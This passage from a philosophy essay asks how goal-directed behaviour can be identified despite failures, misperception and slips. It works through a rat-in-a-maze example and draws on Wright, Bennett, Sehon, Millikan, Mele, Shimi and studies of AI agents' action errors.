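Another way to allow for exceptions is to ask why the behaviour occurs at all. In 1976 Larry Wright proposed an account of this kind, building on Charles Taylor's. Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, states it in two clauses. Behaviour B occurs for the sake of G just in case

1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs *because* it tends to bring about G.

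A behaviour can tend to produce a result even if it sometimes fails to. Suppose a rat that reaches the lit arm finds food there 90% of the time, and that it runs to lit arms because it found food in them when it was young. On a day when the lit arm is empty, running to it still has the same tendency to lead to food and the same explanation, so the rat was after food. This verdict doesn't depend on how the trial turned out or on which circumstances we count as nearest. The second clause also correctly implies that the aimless rat isn't after food, since it goes through the open door because the others are shut, not because that door leads to food.

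The wrong turn is a harder case. The behaviour tends to lead to food if we describe it as heading for the lit arm. But if we describe it as turning into arm 3 when arm 4 is lit, it leads to food in only 10% of such trials, which is worse than choosing an arm at random, and leading to food isn't why the rat does it. Both descriptions are true of the same run. The first gives the answer we want, but we prefer it because it describes what the rat was trying to do.

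Philosophers also disagree about the word "because". Ruth Millikan objected that a fact about what a behaviour tends to do now can't cause that behaviour now. She would change the second clause to say that this instance occurs because earlier instances brought about G. Wright rejected the change, and Koons defends him by arguing that a tendency is a lasting fact about how the world works, so it can help explain what happens at any time. Millikan's version is easier to apply to the rat, since we can look at its training, but it has trouble with anything done for the first time. A person who invents a tool and uses it successfully has a purpose in using it, though no such tool has ever worked before.

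Whichever version we choose, the two clauses apply to some things that have no goals. Ice in a rock crevice keeps the crevice open, and the ice is there because the crevice stays open. A fast current stops a channel from silting up, and it is fast because the channel hasn't silted up. Andrew Woodfield therefore wanted to require that the result also be good for the organism, which excludes ice and water because neither has any welfare. Koons prefers to require that a thing's functions mostly support one another, as those of a living body do.

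The first clause also excludes some behaviour that plainly has a goal, which is a more serious problem for anyone interested in mistakes. A man who swallows a worthless remedy does so to get well, but the remedy doesn't tend to make anyone well. Lowell Nissen, in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior* (online 2022), objects that Wright's account can't handle behaviour directed at impossible goals. The amateur geometer's constructions don't tend to square the circle, so such a tendency can't explain why he draws them. The account therefore allows for mistakes about a particular occasion, such as following a usually reliable lamp when it is wrong, but not mistakes about what works in general.

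It is also unclear how strong a tendency has to be. Someone who applies for a job along with 200 other people is trying to get it, even though she probably won't, however good her application is.

### Counting the failures

If failures are inevitable, we might count them. Manley and Wasserman suggest that a thing is disposed to do M in conditions C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the cases where C holds. They don't exclude masks and finks as abnormal, so a glass can be fragile even if packing protects it in a few of the cases where it is struck, as long as it breaks in enough of the others.

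In the maze, proportions are easy to find because the table gives the probabilities. Elsewhere, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, there are infinitely many possible cases and no obvious way to compare the sizes of different collections of them. What counts as "suitable" also depends heavily on context.

A disposition can also be real and hardly ever show. Kroll's example is his computer's processor, which is disposed to overheat when it has a lot to do, so the computer has a fan. Anyone able to design such a processor would know it needs cooling, so in nearly all cases where such a processor has a lot to do, it doesn't overheat. Similarly, a man who tries every month to escape from a well-run prison may fail every time, because the prison has guards precisely because he and others like him want to get out.

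The job applicant and the prisoner both suggest that we should compare what an agent achieves with what it could have achieved. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give a precise version of this idea. Their *bounded goal-conditioned agent* has a policy that takes a goal, together with everything that has happened so far, and returns an action. Its *failure rate* δ is a number between 0 and 1. For every goal ψ up to a certain complexity, the agent must satisfy

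P(the agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves ψ).

When δ = 0, the agent must do as well as the best possible agent, and when δ = 1, any agent meets the condition. A goal's complexity is measured by its depth *n*, the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in sequence.

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent observes its environment fully, so in the maze the best possible agent would see the food and always reach it. Our rat succeeds with probability 0.70, so its shortfall is 1 − 0.70/1 = 30%. This seems harsh, because the rat can't see the food. If we depart from their definition and compare the rat with the best possible follower of the lamp, which succeeds with probability 0.90, the shortfall is 1 − 0.70/0.90, or about 22%. This second figure reflects the rat's wrong turn but not the lamp's unreliability.

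| Rat | Finds food | Shortfall against a rat that sees the food | Shortfall against the best follower of the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 30% | 22% |
| Cured of the wrong turn | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Chooses an arm at random | 25% | 75% | 72% |

This is clearly better than counting circumstances, which gave the original rat and the cured rat the same score. It also avoids blaming the driver whose road to the hospital was blocked by a fallen tree, as long as even the best possible driver couldn't have foreseen the tree.

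The figures depend, however, on averaging over trials. Richens and colleagues define the best possible agent as one that does its best from every starting state that can occur. If we also apply the bound from every starting state, and count the position of the food as part of that state, the result changes. When the food is in arm 4 and the lamp is truthful, our rat succeeds with probability 0 and the best possible agent with probability 1. The shortfall is 100%, so the rat satisfies the bound only when δ = 1, as any agent does. To get 30%, we have to measure from a point before anyone has placed the food. An agent that always fails in the same circumstance can therefore have a partial shortfall or a total one, depending on how we group the trials.

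The definition also can't be used to work out which goal an agent has, because the goal is an input, like an instruction to a robot. δ measures how well the agent carries out such instructions. Richens and colleagues don't claim to have defined goal-directed behaviour in general. Where success is impossible, even the best possible agent scores zero, so every agent satisfies the bound.

What they do prove is that a fallible agent's behaviour can reveal how its environment works. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. If the agent satisfies the bound for goals of depth up to *n*, where *n* is more than 1, an observer who knows its policy can estimate P with an error of at most

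√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method is to give the agent choices between two incompatible goals. Because the agent can't do much worse than the best possible agent, its choice is evidence of which goal it is more likely to achieve. By varying the goals, the observer can work out the probability behind the choices.

For example, suppose that an action has a certain effect 90% of the time and that the agent's failure rate is 30%. With goals of depth 2, the error could be as large as 0.51, which makes the estimate almost worthless. With goals of depth 100, the error is at most about 0.05. Even if the agent's failure rate is 90%, the error at that depth is at most about 0.13. So even when an agent fails most of the time, its policy can still encode a good deal of accurate information about the world.

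The result doesn't extend to goals that an agent achieves or misses with its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't infer anything about the transition probabilities, even from perfect performance on these goals, because the same policy can be perfect whatever the probabilities are. If we treat the rat's run to an arm as a single action, finding food is a goal of this kind.

They also tested agents that break the bound. In a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 100%. In this small environment, a simplified version of their method still recovered the transition probabilities from the agent's policy with a low average error, as long as the agent's *average* shortfall on long goals was low.

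### A player that always loses

DeepMind's program AlphaGo plays the board game Go at a very high level. In *Focus*, Adam Shimi (2020) imagines it playing AlphaZero, a later and stronger program. AlphaGo would lose consistently, but it would still be playing to win. Shimi observes that a bad player usually loses but seems no less directed at winning than a good one.

Comparing AlphaGo with the best possible player doesn't help. A perfect player would presumably beat AlphaZero most of the time, so AlphaGo's shortfall against AlphaZero is close to 100%. Against a human amateur, the same program's shortfall would be close to zero. We could average over many opponents, but deciding which ones to include raises the problem of normal conditions again.

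The same thing can happen in the maze. Suppose an experimenter rewires the lamps overnight so that they light the wrong arm in 90% of trials instead of 10%. The cured rat still runs to the lit arm but now finds food in only 10% of trials, less often than a rat choosing at random would. It is hard to believe that changing the wiring took away the rat's goal.

Shimi suggests that some minimum competence may be necessary, since if someone plays badly enough, it becomes debatable whether they are trying to win at all. His own proposal compares an agent's behaviour with what training towards the goal would produce, rather than with success.

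It may help to distinguish how far a system can get towards a goal from how efficiently it moves in that direction. Accounts that explain behaviour by goals mostly require only that a system can get some minimum distance towards its goal, and many expect a system that is more strongly directed at its goal to move towards it more efficiently. AlphaZero would beat both AlphaGo and a program that plays random legal moves every time, so we have to look at the moves and not just the results to tell those two apart. AlphaGo would presumably hold out for longer and lose by less.

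### Where to put the lower limit

A lower limit on the success rate would be meant to exclude things that reach a result without pursuing it. An obvious limit is the rate expected by chance, which the original rat comfortably exceeds.

But a rigid habit can do just as well. In a second maze, the food is in arm 3 in 70% of trials and in each of the other arms in 10%, and the lamps work as they did originally. A rat that runs to arm 3 every time, without looking at any lamp, finds the food in 70% of trials. A rat that could see the food would still always succeed, and the best possible follower of the lamp would still succeed in 90%. The rigid rat therefore has shortfalls of 30% and 22%, the same as the original rat in the original maze, so no limit on either shortfall can distinguish the two rats.

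We can fix this by requiring an agent to do better than it could by ignoring its circumstances. For each rat, that means doing better than the best fixed habit for its maze. In the original maze, no fixed choice of arm succeeds more than 25% of the time, and the rat far exceeds that. In the second maze, the best fixed habit is always running to arm 3, so the rigid rat does no better than that.

A routine can respond to circumstances and still seem too rigid to have a goal. The usual example is the digger wasp Sphex. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance while she inspects the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to inspect again. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported doing this to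 one wasp forty times, with the same result each time. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as an illustration of behaviour that looks intelligent until someone interferes with it.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith describes systems as "sphex-ish" when their apparent pursuit of a goal comes from brittle rules of thumb that stop serving the goal when the inputs change a little. He treats this as a matter of degree and suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle. People can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but they also sometimes reach for a biscuit without deciding to. His other example is AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. It adapts to some kinds of variety in ways that reliably help it win, but is brittle in other ways.

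The wasp is a weaker example than its fame suggests. The philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the story's history and found that endless repetition was never the standard result. Fabre saw some wasps stop inspecting after two or three rounds and drag the cricket straight in, but people who retold the story tended to leave these wasps out.

Even if every wasp behaved like the one in the story, it is not clear that a lower limit on success should exclude her. Few crickets move while a wasp is underground, so her routine presumably works nearly every time, and it does much better than any fixed movement would. The case against her rests on one unusual circumstance in which she keeps repeating the same mistake. But the rat also makes the same wrong turn every time arm 4 is lit, which is in a quarter of its trials. A limit high enough to exclude the wasp would therefore exclude the rat too.

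## Can the test allow for misperception?

Success rates could not separate the rat from the wasp, so it may help to judge an action by the situation as the agent takes it to be, whether or not the action works. When Josephine went upstairs for her shoes, her brother had already carried them down to the kitchen. Going upstairs was still sensible, because she wanted her shoes and believed they were upstairs.

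### Bennett's repair

Bennett reaches this idea by correcting his law that an animal with a goal G does whatever would bring it G. The case of the animal that could succeed only by lying down and getting up three times showed that this law is false. The animal fails because it has no information that the routine would work, so the law should mention that information. The corrected law says that whenever the animal *registers* that doing *a* would soon bring it G, it does *a* if it physically can.

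Bennett uses *registration* to mean a system's having information, true or false, about its situation. Belief is one kind of registration, and he thinks it differs from simpler kinds only in degree. He is less interested in where belief begins than in how registration and goals together produce behaviour.

We can rewrite the strict condition in the same way. For each circumstance *c*, let R(*c*) be the set of actions that the agent registers as ones that would bring about the goal. The *registration condition* is then that

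for every *c* in C, if R(*c*) is not empty, then *b*(*c*) is in R(*c*).

The only change is that R(*c*) replaces K(*c*), the set of actions that would actually bring about the goal. The two sets differ whenever the agent misperceives its situation.

Suppose the rat registers food in whichever arm is lit. Then R(*c*) contains only the lit arm, and we can sort the eight circumstances by whether the rat goes there and whether it eats.

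| | Finds food | Misses food |
|---|---|---|
| Ends up in the lit arm | 3 circumstances, 67.5% | 3 circumstances, 7.5% |
| Ends up in another arm | 1 circumstance, 2.5% | 1 circumstance, 22.5% |

The rat's action fits what the lamp indicates in six of the eight circumstances, or 75% of trials. Its three failures in the top row no longer count against it, because each time it went where the lamp indicated. Its single success in the bottom row, where its two errors cancel, now does count against it. This seems a better result than the strict condition gave.

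The wrong turn is still a problem. When arm 4 is lit, the rat registers food in arm 4 but ends up in arm 3. Because the condition must hold for every *c*, this one failure implies that the rat is not after food. The cured rat, which always reaches the lit arm, meets the condition in all eight circumstances, although it finds food in only four. Errors that an agent makes with true information will need a different change to the condition.

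Even so, the change deals with several earlier difficulties. After the overnight rewiring of the lamps, the cured rat still goes where it registers food, so it still meets the condition. The cat at the empty mousehole also meets the condition as long as it registers a mouse in the hole, whether or not there is a real mouse behind the stove.

The strict condition could not exclude a rolling stone from having the amateur geometer's goal without also excluding the geometer. But he thinks his next construction will work, so R(*c*) is not empty, although K(*c*) always is. We can now require that the agent register some way of reaching the goal in at least one circumstance. This requirement admits the geometer and excludes the stone, which never registers anything.

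### Why a thermostat needs no such explanation

Even if a stone registers nothing, a thermostat might. Suppose someone uses one to keep a room at about 68 degrees. When the room cools, the thermostat "registers" that closing its switch would warm the room, and it closes the switch. We could even say that a thermostat in direct sunlight misperceives the room's temperature.

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett thinks this description illustrates how goals and information fit together, but denies that it is a good explanation of what the thermostat does. The switch closes whenever its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens whenever it rises to 70. This one mechanism accounts for all the behaviour we wanted to explain, and we can describe it completely without treating 68 degrees as a goal. When a single mechanical explanation covers the same behaviour as an explanation by goals,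 Bennett prefers the mechanical one because it is more basic and its concepts apply more widely.

He generalises this into what he calls the *unity condition*. A system has genuine goals and thoughts only if some class of its behaviour can be explained by a single account in terms of a goal, but not by any one mechanical generalisation. For example, an animal may get food by running, climbing, digging and keeping still, in response to many different sights, sounds and smells. The movements share no muscular pattern, and the stimuli share no smell or colour. The common factor is that each time the animal has evidence that a certain movement would get it food, and it makes that movement.

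A chameleon that catches flies with its tongue is less clear. We might say it wants the fly and thinks flicking out its tongue is the way to get it. Bennett expects that most thoughtful people would withdraw this explanation if they discovered that one simple mechanism linked the fly's position to the tongue's movement. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature can surely have only one way of catching flies and still mean to catch them. Bennett replies that this depends on what sets the movement off. A creature that makes the same movement in response to a wide variety of clues meets the unity condition, but if there is only one kind of stimulus and one kind of movement, he sees no strong reason to say that the creature is pursuing anything.

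An awkward consequence of Bennett's view is that the maze results alone would not entitle us to say that the rat was looking for food. The mechanical generalisation "When a lamp comes on, the rat runs towards it", with a clause added for the wrong turn, covers every row of the table. We are confident that the rat is looking for food because we know that rats also follow smells, gnaw through boxes and dig up buried grain.

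Variety alone is not quite enough either, because it could be a coincidence. Bennett imagines a man who hates about forty of the cities he knows, each for a different reason, and these happen to be exactly the ones with a ward system of government. This gives us no reason to expect that he will hate the next ward-system city he comes to know. Similarly, an animal could have many mechanisms that get it food without our being able to predict that it would get food in some new way.

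A counterfactual test depends on such predictions. If we have never seen the animal dig, we need a reason to think that its various ways of getting food are connected before we can say it would have dug for food underground. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, finds two possible connections. The animal may have inherited the mechanisms behind what we have seen it do because they got food for its ancestors, in which case it has probably inherited others that do the same. Or it may learn from experience, in which case it has probably picked up ways of getting food that we have not yet seen.

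### Sehon's version

Sehon arrives at a similar condition by thinking about how we explain what people do. He holds that, given two theories of an agent, it is unreasonable to believe the one on which she is significantly less rational. An agent is rational, in his sense, to the extent that she acts in ways appropriate for achieving her goals and has goals that are of value. We judge both given her circumstances, her intentional states (such as her beliefs and desires) and her epistemic situation, which is roughly what she is in a position to know. Someone with false beliefs can therefore act quite rationally, as Josephine does when she looks for her shoes in the wrong place.

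We also have to keep our theory of the agent consistent with what we observe and with a reasonably simple view of the world. Suppose Josephine comes downstairs with a favourite toy instead of her shoes, and says she never heard her father mention shoes. We would conclude that she went up to get the toy. We could still hold that she went up for her shoes if we supposed that she fetched them and they turned into the toy on the stairs, but that would leave much more unexplained.

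Sehon's principle does not perfectly match the basic form of his counterfactual. Under the principle, we judge Josephine by what she believes, but the counterfactual is that, other things equal, she would have done something else if getting her shoes had *required* it. When the shoes are in the kitchen and she goes upstairs, only the phrase "other things equal" can keep the conditional from being false, as with the man who missed his train.

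A simpler solution is to put the information into the "if" part of the conditional. If Josephine had believed that getting her shoes required going to the kitchen, she would have gone there. Sehon's examples about her already have this form, as does one of the conditionals that Löhrer (2006) uses to illustrate Sehon's method in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*. A man goes to a café, and we want to know whether he went to meet his friends or to get out of his office. If he only wanted to get out, a walk would have done just as well. If he wanted to meet his friends, he would hardly have gone had he known that they were somewhere else.

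Putting the information into the "if" part also removes an ambiguity in the maze. When the food was in arm 1 and a misleading light was in arm 2, whether the rat would have gone to arm 2 *if the food had been there* depended on what we held fixed about the lamp. We can instead ask whether the rat would have gone to arm 1 *if it had registered food there*, which requires arm 1 to be lit. It is lit when the food is there and the lamp is accurate, and also when the food is in arm 4 and the lamp is misleading. The rat goes to arm 1 in both circumstances, so the answer is yes whichever is nearer to the actual one.

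The same method gives a definite no for arm 4. Whenever arm 4 is lit, the rat takes its wrong turn, wherever the food is. We no longer have to decide what to hold fixed about the lamp, because the rat's behaviour depends on which lamp is on, and the rat cannot detect whether that lamp correctly marks the food.

### Can we know what an agent registers without knowing its goal?

Each of these conditions assumes that we can find out what the agent registers or believes. We usually infer this from its behaviour and assumptions about what it wants. Bennett says that beliefs are functions from desires to behaviour, and desires are functions from beliefs to behaviour, so together they predict what an animal will do.

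If there were nothing more to either, the registration condition would rule nothing out, because we could assign any goal to anything and adjust its beliefs to match. We could say that the stone on the hillside is trying to reach the summit but believes the summit is at the bottom. We could also give the original rat a perfect record by saying that it registers food in arm 3 whenever arm 4 is lit, so that its wrong turn counts as a misperception.

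Sehon recognises this danger. He says that if we credit people with crazy enough beliefs and desires, we can claim that Josephine went upstairs to get to France or to become Pope. Löhrer raises a related worry, which is that Sehon's procedure starts from an action and looks for the purpose it would best serve, whereas people usually start with a purpose and then look for the means. The procedure reminds Löhrer of Pascal's satire on Jesuit morality, in which a man who wants to fight a duel can justify it by aiming to defend his honour instead of taking revenge.

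Sehon answers that such interpretations fail to make sense of the person. Josephine has no reason to think that France is upstairs, so a theory that attributes this belief to her makes her out to be less rational than one on which she wants her shoes. This answer works well for people, whose evidence we often know, but it is harder to apply to a rat because we know less about what would be reasonable for a rat to believe.

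Bennett's later account avoids asking about beliefs directly. For each thing that an animal does, he defines a *comparison set* of environments. An environment belongs to the set if

- it is relevantly similar to the actual one, given what the animal can perceive, and
- there really is something that the animal can do in it that will bring it food.

Behaviour that we explain by the goal of food must then be of a kind that *would be likely to* bring food if the actual environment belonged to the set. The actual environment usually does belong to the set, but it need not. For example, a cat may be waiting at an empty mousehole that looks and smells like one with a mouse inside. If there were a mouse inside, waiting would be likely to catch it.

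We can calculate the probability of success in the maze. In 22.5% of all trials, arm 2 is lit and the food is in arm 2. In another 2.5%, arm 2 is lit but the food is in arm 1. The rat cannot tell these cases apart, so running to arm 2 when it is lit brings food with probability 22.5/25, or 90%. When arm 4 is lit, the rat ends up in arm 3, which brings food with probability 2.5/25, or 10%. We reach the same verdicts with the comparison set as with the registration condition, without having to say anything about what the rat believes.

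The definition of the set mentions food, which is the goal we are trying to establish, but I don't think this makes it viciously circular. As a defender of Bennett might say, whether an animal could get food in some environment is a fact about the animal and the food, and we can discover it without knowing what the animal wants. We can define one comparison set for food and another for warmth, and see which fits the animal's behaviour better.

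The comparison set is empty for the amateur geometer, because ruler and compass cannot square the circle in any environment, so this version of the test again fails to count him as pursuing that goal. This version also doesn't specify how to measure what is "likely". After an experimenter rewires the lamps, running to the lit arm brings food 10% of the time, but it brought food 90% of the time in the trials in which the rat learned the habit. To say that the rat is still looking for food, we have to use the old trials, which means deciding which conditions are normal.

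More than one goal may also fit the same behaviour. Bennett considers an animal that snaps at small dark things. It usually catches a fly, but sometimes the wind blows a piece of bark past and it swallows that instead. We could say that the animal always thinks it is getting a fly and is sometimes wrong, or that it always thinks, correctly, that it is getting something small and dark.

To choose between them, Bennett looks at what else the animal does. If it has other ways of catching flies and ignores every other chance to eat bark, it probably has the goal of eating flies and swallows bark by mistake. We can treat the rat similarly, since "going to the light" fits its behaviour in the maze as well as "going where it registers food". Outside the maze, we could see whether it digs for grain in the dark, and whether it crosses its cage to reach a lamp that has never had food near it. If it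 digs for the grain and ignores the lamp, "going where it registers food" is the better explanation of its behaviour in the maze too.

This is still somewhat circular, because we use the animal's goals to work out what it registers and what it registers to work out its goals. But the circularity is much less worrying when there is a lot of behaviour to explain. Each additional behaviour can rule out some combinations of goals and registered information, just as adding equations can narrow the possible values of two unknowns to a single solution.

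### Bacteria with magnets

Some organisms do so little that there is hardly any other behaviour to look at. In a 1986 paper on misrepresentation, the philosopher Fred Dretske discussed marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets line up with the earth's magnetic field, which slopes downwards towards the north in the northern hemisphere. Northern bacteria survive by swimming along it into deeper water with little oxygen, because oxygen is poisonous to them. But if someone reverses the field with a bar magnet, the bacteria swim up towards the surface and may die.

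It is natural to say that the bacteria are seeking safe water and that the bar magnet misleads them. This is a misperception only if they register something false. If a bacterium's magnet registers the direction of safe water, it registers something false. But if it registers only the direction of the magnetic field around it, the bacterium has made no mistake, since the field does point that way.

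Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, explains it with a standard example in which someone sees a horse in the dark and thinks "cow". If a thought is about whatever causes it, this thought might be about cows or horses in the dark, which would make it true. The problem is to explain why the thought is only about cows, and therefore false.

One popular solution appeals to evolution. The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that what a signal represents depends on the conditions that historically allowed the organism to use it successfully. Following the magnet helped the ancestors of these bacteria only when it led them to water with little oxygen, so on her view the magnet represents the direction of such water, and misrepresents it near a bar magnet.

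John Haugeland doubted that biology could support this kind of verdict. Toribio discusses his example of a bird that has evolved to avoid yellow butterflies, most of which are poisonous. One day it rejects one of the rare harmless ones. Haugeland argued that a healthy bird in good light has responded to yellow just as it should, so we have no grounds for saying that it mistook the butterfly for a poisonous one. Toribio disagrees, because the bird behaves as if a harmless butterfly were poisonous, although nothing in the bird has broken down. She calls this *mindless misrepresentation* and contrasts it with the mistakes of people who can give reasons for their beliefs and should have known better. The bacterium near the bar magnet would presumably be another case.

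Dretske was more cautious, and thought that nothing about the bacterium forces us to say its magnet is supposed to indicate safe water rather than the direction of the local field. His solution required an organism that can learn to recognise the same thing by new signs. If an animal can learn to recognise food by a sound as well as by a smell, it is much harder to say that it only registers the smell.

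Bennett would probably say that the bacterium does not register anything, because a single mechanism explains how it swims. He responds this way to a similar example from Daniel Dennett, a vending machine that accepts both American quarters and Panamanian quarter-balboas. After years in the United States, the machine is moved to Panama, and Dennett asks when and why quarters become the wrong coins. Bennett replies that the machine is too simple for us to need an answer. We can say that it never makes errors without having to say the same of animals with complex behaviour.

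This reply protects the registration condition, but it means the bacterium is not seeking safe water in Bennett's sense. Anyone who thinks it is must rely on something other than a counterfactual test of its behaviour. We expect the bacterium to swim the same way in every circumstance, whether we say that it follows the magnetic field or that it seeks safe water and takes the field as a sign of it. Millikan can prefer the second description only because she also considers the history of the species.

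### Joe's radio

People give us plenty of behaviour to consider, but counterfactuals may still fail to show what someone is aiming at. A reviewer of Sehon's 2016 book gives the example of Joe, who turns up his radio. He may want to annoy his wife or to scare the cat. If he would have turned it up even if his wife had been out shopping, that seems to show that he wanted to scare the cat. The reviewer objects that Joe may still have done it to annoy his wife.

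The example doesn't specify whether Joe would have *known* that his wife was out, and the answer depends on this.

| If his wife had been out and ... | Joe wants only to annoy his wife | Joe wants only to scare the cat |
|---|---|---|
| Joe had not known | he turns it up | he turns it up |
| Joe had known | he leaves it alone | he turns it up |

Suppose Joe would still have turned up the radio if his wife had been out. If he would have thought she was still in the next room, this is no evidence of which goal he had, because he would have turned it up with either one. If he would have known she was out, it is good evidence that annoying her was not his only aim. The reviewer's objection therefore works against a test that changes where Joe's wife is, but it is much weaker against one that changes where he thinks she is.

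It does not disappear altogether, because Joe might have a second reason. Perhaps he turned up the radio to annoy his wife, but if he had known she was out, he would have thought of the cat and turned the radio up anyway. Löhrer (2016), in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, quotes a more careful example of this kind from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Al has two reasons to mow his lawn this morning. It suits his schedule, and it would get back at his neighbour, who recently woke him by mowing at dawn. He mows for only one of these reasons.

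We may suppose that either reason would have been enough. If Al had known that his neighbour was away, he would still have mowed because the time was convenient, and if the time had been inconvenient, he would still have mowed for revenge. Both conditionals are true whichever reason he acted on, even though they already allow for what he knows. A more detailed conditional might help, such as whether Al would have used a leaf blower if he had thought that his neighbour could sleep through the mower but not the leaf blower. But since he really does want revenge, he might have used it even if he was in fact mowing for convenience.

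Mele and others would settle the matter by asking which reason caused Al to mow. Sehon holds that there is simply a fact about which goal Al directed his behaviour at, and that this fact makes the relevant counterfactuals true. Löhrer defends a similar view, and argues that neither side can claim an advantage here without assuming its own theory. If Sehon is right, counterfactuals are evidence of a person's goal, and we should not expect them to define it. This fits the basic form of his test, which gives only a necessary condition for having a certain goal.

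### Norm and the Martians

Another of Mele's examples raises the question whether an agent whose behaviour fits his beliefs must be acting. Norm is about to climb a ladder to fetch his hat from the roof. Martians read his mind, paralyse his body, and use electrical jolts to move it up the ladder just as he intended. If they detect any sign that he is about to change his mind, they give him back control.

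Norm's behaviour passes the test even when it takes his beliefs into account. If he had believed his hat was in the garage, he would have intended to go there, and the Martians would have moved him there. His behaviour also passes if he is mistaken. If the hat has blown into the garden, his body still goes up the ladder, which suits his belief that the hat is on the roof. But Mele holds that Norm isn't acting, because the Martians are controlling his body.

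Sehon replies that Norm *is* acting. If Norm had been about to squeeze a trigger to kill someone, we would hold him fully responsible for the killing, and Sehon takes this as evidence that the movement was Norm's action. Sehon also describes Jane, who has a paralysed finger. Doctors give her a device that detects when she is about to move it, and a computer then makes the finger move just as she planned. He thinks we would treat these movements like any others Jane makes.

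The reviewer of Sehon's book is not convinced by either argument. Someone who doubts that Norm squeezed the trigger will also doubt that he is responsible for it, and someone who thinks that the computer moves Jane's finger can deny that she moves it. Jane's case still seems to favour Sehon, because her device does what her nerves used to do, and it would be strange if she could never again point at anything.

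The reviewer then changes the example so that the Martians take over before Norm has formed any desire or intention to climb, knowing him well enough to predict that he would soon have decided to fetch his hat. Sehon agrees that Norm is not acting in this case, and says his theory doesn't imply that he is. Norm would be amazed to find himself walking to the ladder, and we can't make good sense of his amazement if we say he was going there to get his hat. The reviewer answers that people can be surprised by their own actions, and recalls wandering into the kitchen, deep in thought, because of the smell of fresh cookies.

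The conditionals about Norm's beliefs don't help here, whoever is right about the amazement. If he had believed his hat was in the garage, the Martians would have predicted he would go there and moved him there instead. That is true whether they wait for him to form an intention or start moving him without one.

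## Can the test allow for miscalculation and slips?

The registration condition allows for errors caused by a misleading lamp, but not for the rat's wrong turn. The rat takes this turn in the two circumstances where arm 4 is lit, which together make up 25% of trials. In one, the lamp is accurate, and in the other, the rat doesn't go to the arm the misleading lamp indicates, so false information doesn't explain the wrong turn in either case.

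We could treat such errors as false information after all. The man who missed his train had subtracted wrongly, so by the time he set off he believed that leaving at 9:50 would get him there. R(*c*) is the set of actions that the agent registers as ways of reaching the goal. If what he registers includes the conclusions he drew as well as the facts he started from, then leaving at 9:50 was in the set, and he didn't violate the registration condition. Similarly, if the rat miscalculates which corridor leads to arm 4, we could say that it registers the wrong corridor as the way to the food.

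This is reasonable for a man who can show us his sum. But our only evidence of the rat's false conclusion is the wrong turn itself, so we would be attributing to the rat whatever conclusion makes its behaviour fit the goal. The proposal also doesn't account for slips, since the woman in the lift knew which button was for the third floor when she pressed the one for the fourth.

Not everyone accepts that there are errors of this last kind. According to Frost's *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* (2012), the philosopher Lloyd Humberstone traces all mistakes in action to false beliefs. Frost sides with Elizabeth Anscombe, who in *Intention* (1957) imagines telling herself that she is pressing Button A while she is actually pressing Button B. Since she might have confused the two buttons, Frost offers a clearer case, in which she reaches for Button A and clumsily stubs her thumb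 on the side of the machine. She needn't have any false belief about the buttons or about where her thumb was.

If we can question an agent, we can measure how often it acts wrongly despite having the right information. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, did this with AI models that choose an agent's next action from a list, nearly all of them in a single step and without writing out reasoning. For each of 19,663 situations from text games, simulated households, customer service and other tasks, they asked a model what to do next and, separately, factual questions such as whether the last action had worked and what the agent was carrying. For the six most accurate models, 73–85% of wrong actions occurred in situations where the model had answered every factual question correctly.

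That range may overstate how often the models decided badly. The questions may have missed a fact that mattered, and in the simulated environments 5–42% of a model's "wrong" actions were as good as the official answer. To deal with missing facts, Li and colleagues generated 1,200 situations in which four facts and a short list of rules determined the right action. JEV, a commercial model, answered questions about these facts almost perfectly. It also chose the right action every time when given only a summary of the facts, but only 79% of the time when given the full record of events. In about half of its 251 errors, it skipped a rule that took precedence and applied a later one whose condition was true. This is miscalculation, since JEV could report the facts but combined them wrongly.

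### What a limited search would find

One way to excuse miscalculation is to require only what a limited search for the right action would produce. For example, a chess player who looks two moves ahead may lose her queen to a threat that is three moves away. She is still looking for a way to win, with the time and skill she has. For each circumstance *c*, let L(*c*) be the set of actions that some limited search for ways to reach the goal could produce, given what the agent registers. The requirement is then that

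for every *c* in C, *b*(*c*) is in L(*c*).

The difficulty is deciding which searches to allow. Shimi's proposal in *Focus*, which he introduced with the example of AlphaGo losing to AlphaZero, uses learning instead of search. He treats a goal as a set of states of the world. He then imagines training an agent by *reinforcement learning*, in which a learner tries actions and gradually comes to favour those that lead to reward. The reward is 1 in the goal states and 0 elsewhere. Shimi collects all the policies that this training could produce, including those from its early stages, when the learner is still bad at reaching the goal. The closer an agent's policy is to one of these, the greater its *focus* on the goal. He suggests measuring the distance between two policies that involve no randomness by counting the states in which they choose different actions.

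By this measure, the rat is as focused on food as it could be, despite its wrong turn. Imagine a learner that tries arms at random under each light until it finds food, then always repeats the arm that worked under that light. When arm 4 is lit, the food is in arm 4 in 90% of trials and in arm 3 in the other 10%, so the learner has a 10% chance of settling on arm 3. If it does, and it settles on the lit arm under each of the other lights, it has the same policy as the original rat.

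A rat that ran to arm 3 whichever lamp was on would be less focused. Arm 3 never has food when arm 1 or arm 2 is lit, so no such learner would settle on it under those lights.

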